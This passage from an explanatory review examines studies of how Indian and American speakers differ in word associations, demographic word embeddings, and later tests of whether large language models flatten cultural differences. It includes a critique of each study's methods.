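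The Indian writers in the values study fit that description, since 96% had at least some college education and 53% were between 26 and 34. Among the Americans, 88% had some college education, and the most common age range was 35 to 54. Pew Research Center found that 51% of the American workers it surveyed on the site had a college degree, compared with 36% of working adults in the country.

Indians who do paid tasks online in English may have more in common with Americans than other Indians do. If so, the surveys understate the difference between the countries. But someone who grew up speaking Hindi or Tamil may also know fewer English set phrases, which could produce different associations without any difference in outlook. The regression can't correct for this because it includes only country, gender and age. Wilson adds that the American essays came from an earlier survey and the Indian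 ones from a later round, so differences between the countries could also reflect when the essays were collected.

Some country labels may also be wrong. In *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, O'Brochta and Parikh surveyed Indian workers and found that 26% passed questions meant to detect foreigners in American surveys, while 3% claimed to be in the United States. Indians mislabeled as American would usually make the two countries look more alike, so this problem is unlikely to explain the 94%.

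With only two countries, it is also hard to tell what explains a difference, since India and the United States differ in wealth, religion, schooling and how many people speak English at home. Adding Britain and Nigeria, for example, would help show whether "guilt" is an American answer to "admit" or a common one among native speakers.

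## Models told who is writing, and the later claims about culture in AI

Garimella and colleagues also used the 2017 association survey to test computer models. They trained the models on blogs, then had them predict the words that Indians, Americans, men and women would associate with each stimulus. If a model did better when given the bloggers' group, software could make practical use of group differences in word use.

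### Tagging words by group

The models build on skip-gram, which learns embeddings by making this quantity as large as possible:

J = (1/T) Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(wᵢ₊ⱼ | wᵢ).

Here T is the number of words in the text, i runs over all of them, and j runs over the few nearest positions on each side of word i. J is high when the model gives a high probability to the neighbours that occur in the text.

This formula doesn't depend on the writer, so the researchers changed the text instead. When a woman writes "mother", the program replaces it with a tagged form, "mother_female", and learns to predict the untagged words around it. When a man writes it, the program uses "mother_male". Each form gets its own embedding, but both predict neighbours from the same vocabulary, so the program can still compare them. If women write "formula" mostly near "baby" and "milk", and men write it mostly near "equation",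 the two embeddings become less similar. A second version of the model also tags the neighbours. To predict an association, the program finds the word whose embedding has the highest cosine with that of the stimulus, and removes any tag.

The main measure, called "best", divides the number of people who gave the model's answer by the number who gave the most common answer. Suppose 200 Indians respond to "health", and 50 of them say "wealth" and 20 say "good". A model that answers "good" scores 20/50 = 0.4, and one that answers "wealth" scores 1.

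In a footnote, Garimella and colleagues say that even humans could score only about 0.24, because on average 24% of respondents gave the most common answer. That doesn't fit the printed formula, which always gives the most common answer a score of 1. It would fit if the program divided by the total number of respondents, as the paper's other measures do. In the example, "wealth" would then score 50/200 = 0.25. Either the formula or the footnote must be wrong, and the results look better if it's the formula. A score of 0.08 is a third of a maximum of 0.24, but less than a tenth of a maximum of 1. Comparisons between models are safer, as long as the researchers scored them all the same way.

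| Model and training text | India | United States | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags, balanced blogs | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Tagged words, balanced blogs | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Tagged words and neighbours, balanced blogs | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Tagged words, all blogs | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Tagging helped with Indian associations and slightly hurt performance on American ones. The researchers suggested that Americans might be harder to predict because their society is so diverse, but the last row counts against this. The model predicted Americans better than Indians when it used the full collection, which had 825,000 American posts, compared with about 33,000 in the balanced one.

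Tagging also reduces the training text for each word, because the American version of a word is trained only on American posts, while the untagged word is trained on everyone's. That may be why the tags helped so little for the United States until there was more text. With more text, though, the score for men fell from 0.13 to 0.09. The paper also reports no result for an untagged model trained on the full collection, so the tags may not have caused any of the gains there.

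### Combining what is known about a person

A predictive keyboard could suggest better words if it learned from its owner's writing, but a new owner hasn't written anything yet. In *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (2020), Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues, including Mihalcea, tried using text by people who share the owner's age, gender, religion or location instead. They searched Reddit comments for statements such as "I am a Christian" or "I live in", and labelled about 62,000 users. In a manual check of 100 users, at least 94% of the labels for age, gender and location were right, but only 78% of those for religion.

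For each word, the program learns a generic embedding and an adjustment for each group:

e(word, group) = e(word) + d(word, group).

The embedding of "health" can then differ by age. Its nearest neighbours include "regen" and "mana", terms from video games, among users under 30, and "care" and "reform" among older ones. This is a real difference in sense, though it presumably appears because younger users talk more about games. For a young Christian woman in Canada, the system joins each word's generic embedding to the four for her groups, giving 500 numbers per word instead of 100. If a user hasn't stated their religion, it uses an embedding for "unknown".

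Welch and colleagues tested how well a language model predicted the next word with these embeddings. They measured this by perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | earlier words)),

where N is the number of words predicted. A model that always had to guess among 100 equally likely words would have a perplexity of 100, so lower is better. Generic embeddings gave 116.0, and adding all four attributes gave 107.7. A simpler design, which adjusted every word in the same way for a given group, gave 116.7 and so didn't help. In a separate test on 100 prolific users, group embeddings did about as well (61.80) as embeddings trained on each user's own writing (61.69), while generic ones gave 63.94.

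Whether the improvement came from knowing about the groups is less clear. Location was unknown for 83% of the users, yet adding it alone lowered perplexity to 109.7, almost as far as adding gender (109.4), which was known for 90%. The researchers suggest that keeping a detail private may itself be informative. But among the 354 users with all four attributes known, adding location alone gave a perplexity of 112.9, slightly worse than the 112.1 for generic embeddings. Part of the improvement may therefore come from adding a second set of embeddings, whatever the labels. Welch and colleagues tried a larger generic embedding, which made little difference. They don't report joining several generic embeddings for this test, but when they did so for word associations, the combination did better than any single generic embedding.

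Using all four attributes together improved predictions for every group in the main test. Among the 354 users, however, it didn't improve predictions for Hindus or people in Asia, the groups the model already predicted worst.

The researchers also went back to the 2017 association data, this time with about 1.4 billion words of Reddit comments, some 20 times as much text as before. Without labels, the "best" score was 0.18 for India and 0.21 for the United States, compared with 0.09 and 0.03 for the better of the two tagged models in 2017. Adding location lowered the scores to 0.17 and 0.19, while adding gender or age raised them slightly. Few users gave an Indian location, so the program used one label for all of Asia, which may explain the lower score for India but not the one for the United States. In this comparison, using a much larger and different collection of text changed the scores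 far more than adding a location label did.

Welch and colleagues are cautious about deploying such a system. They prefer that people volunteer their details, knowing this will change the predictions they receive, because a system that guesses those details will sometimes be wrong. Their gender labels allowed only "male", "female" and "unknown", and most of their users were young, male, atheist and American. They warn that the method could strengthen biases, and that others could use it to profile a minority or imitate its style and infiltrate an online community.

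### A control for the extra text

Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2022), in *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, tried a similar idea on BERT, an early example of the transformer networks behind today's language models. A transformer computes a word's embedding from the sentence around it, rather than giving the word one fixed embedding. The researchers gave BERT extra training on Trustpilot reviews from Denmark, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, training it both to fill in missing words and to predict the reviewer's gender or age group.

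After the extra training on gender, a multilingual BERT's score for classifying reviews as positive, negative or neutral rose from 67.0 to 68.6 out of 100. But a control model trained on the same reviews without labels reached 68.0, so most of the gain came from training on more reviews. When the researchers started with versions of BERT made for each language, the gender labels added only about half a point over the control, which wasn't statistically significant. Training with age labels gave slightly worse results than the control.

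The full-collection test in 2017 needed a control like this. Hung and colleagues studied only gender and age, and only in five Western countries, so labeling text as Indian might still help a transformer. But their result makes it risky to attribute an improvement to demographic information when the model was also trained on more relevant text.

### From word use to "WEIRD" AI

*Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern about using one model for everyone to large language models. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan coined the term WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) in 2010 to criticise psychologists for studying such a narrow part of humanity. Mihalcea and colleagues don't think the term fits AI exactly, but they think a similarly narrow range of people build AI and benefit from it.

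They argue that models often misunderstand a culture because they lack knowledge of it or fail to recognise when to use what they have. They also say that models often describe a culture as an outsider would. Their broadest claim is that a large model acts like a single "super-human" that homogenises cultures and erases whole bodies of knowledge.

Their example of the outsider's view is Petru, an 11-year-old in Romania who asks an AI system for male role models. It suggests Nicolae Ceauşescu, the country's former dictator, because he "played a significant role in the Romanian history". They don't name a model or say how often this happens, so the story is best read as an illustration. The mistake might not be cultural, because a system that doesn't distinguish importance from merit could recommend a dictator from any country.

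In *Cultural influences on the measurement of personal values through words* (2016), Wilson, Mihalcea and colleagues had already warned that developers might build a model in one culture and deploy it in another, "leading to unforeseen consequences". The 2016 study of values essays and the 2025 paper both cite the WEIRD critique. The 2025 paper also cites Welch and colleagues for its claim that AI has to allow for people who belong to more than one culture.

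However, it doesn't cite any of Garimella's papers. Its claim that models do better on questions about the United States is based on direct tests of language models, including one that Mihalcea co-wrote in 2024. The word studies may well have shaped Mihalcea's later views, but that is an inference from the shared theme and author.

The word studies couldn't have established the later claims, because a language model doesn't necessarily erase the differences they found between groups of people. Inferring that it does is easier to defend for an ordinary skip-gram model, which has to represent everyone's "health" with the same numbers. A large language model can learn both Indian and American associations from its training text and produce either one, depending on the prompt. Finding out whether it does so requires tests on the models themselves.

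### Tests on language models

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the closest modern counterpart to the 2017 experiment in *From Word to World*. They compared the word associations of two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with those of people from the United States, the United Kingdom, Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and China. They first asked the models what "people" associate with a word, then named the culture in the prompt. The scores, out of 100, show how many of a group's associations appeared among the model's top 20, with extra weight for the most common ones.

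| Human group | Llama, no culture named | Llama, culture named | Qwen, no culture named | Qwen, culture named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.5 | 61.0 | 35.9 | 50.7 |
| United Kingdom | 35.9 | 49.3 | 30.0 | 39.9 |
| Oceania | 33.7 | 45.9 | 28.4 | 37.6 |
| China | 24.0 | 29.8 | 24.1 | 42.8 |

Both models came closest to the American answers, which Dai and colleagues interpret as a bias towards American culture. Qwen's score for China rose by almost 19 points when the prompt named the culture, so the model had knowledge that it didn't use by default. Llama's rose by only 6 points, which looks more like a lack of knowledge. These results fit the two kinds of failure that Mihalcea and colleagues describe.

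The size of the American advantage is less certain. Dai and colleagues had different numbers of participants from each group, and a smaller sample gives a noisier list of associations, which is harder for any model to match. Even after they trained Llama on each group's own associations, it scored 80 for the United States, 62 for the United Kingdom and 59 for Oceania. Some of the gap may therefore come from the human data. The Chinese participants also answered in Mandarin, so comparing them with the other groups mixes culture with language. The study didn't include India, the other half of the 2017 survey.

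Other studies of word associations are relevant to homogenisation in general but don't compare countries. Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, found that language models gave more predictable associations to emotional words than people did. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in Slovene and English that found less varied vocabulary in the models' answers.

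Stronger evidence that models flatten national differences comes from a study of social norms. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to estimate how people in 90 societies would rate 150 scenarios, each of which placed a behaviour such as flirting or reading a newspaper in a particular situation. The researchers already had ratings from more than 25,000 people. For each scenario, they calculated

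compression = (spread of the model's estimates across societies) ÷ (spread of the survey averages across societies).

A value of 1 would mean the model got the amount of variation right. The averages for the four models ranged from 0.43 to 0.49, so they made societies look less than half as different as the survey did. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did, so a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers doesn't explain the small differences between societies. The models were also poor at judging which societies were more accepting of a behaviour. Their average correlation with the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, though it was higher for kissing and flirting.

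When the prompt didn't name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth model those estimates were second closest. But the ratings weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. The models seem to default to their own estimates of how Americans would answer, which can be wrong.

Using local languages made the estimates vary more between societies but didn't always make them more accurate. None of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the information is missing from the models or the prompts failed to bring it out.

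### Cultural range and human rights

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, raise a difficulty for efforts to make models less Western. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen answer questions from the World Values Survey, then measured how similar each model's answers were to those of people in WEIRD countries. They also used three models to judge whether the answers violated articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. BLOOM and Qwen were the least aligned with WEIRD countries, and the researchers report that models with low alignment were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers judged to violate human rights. BLOOM and Llama-3, for example, agreed that a man who can't father children "is not a real man".

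GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate, at 11.9%, and BLOOM the highest, at 15.6%. But GPT-3.5, the model most aligned with WEIRD countries overall, had almost the same rate as Qwen (13.9% and 14.0%). Under the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate. Five models are too few to show that cultural alignment caused these differences, especially since the models also differ in size and training.

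Some of the "violations" are also questionable. One was the answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running, which describes a violation without endorsing it.

The concern about discriminatory answers is still reasonable, but it applies more to the values a model expresses than to its knowledge of other people's values. A model could correctly report that only 23% of respondents in Tajikistan said a man is never justified in beating his wife, while giving "never justified" as its own answer.
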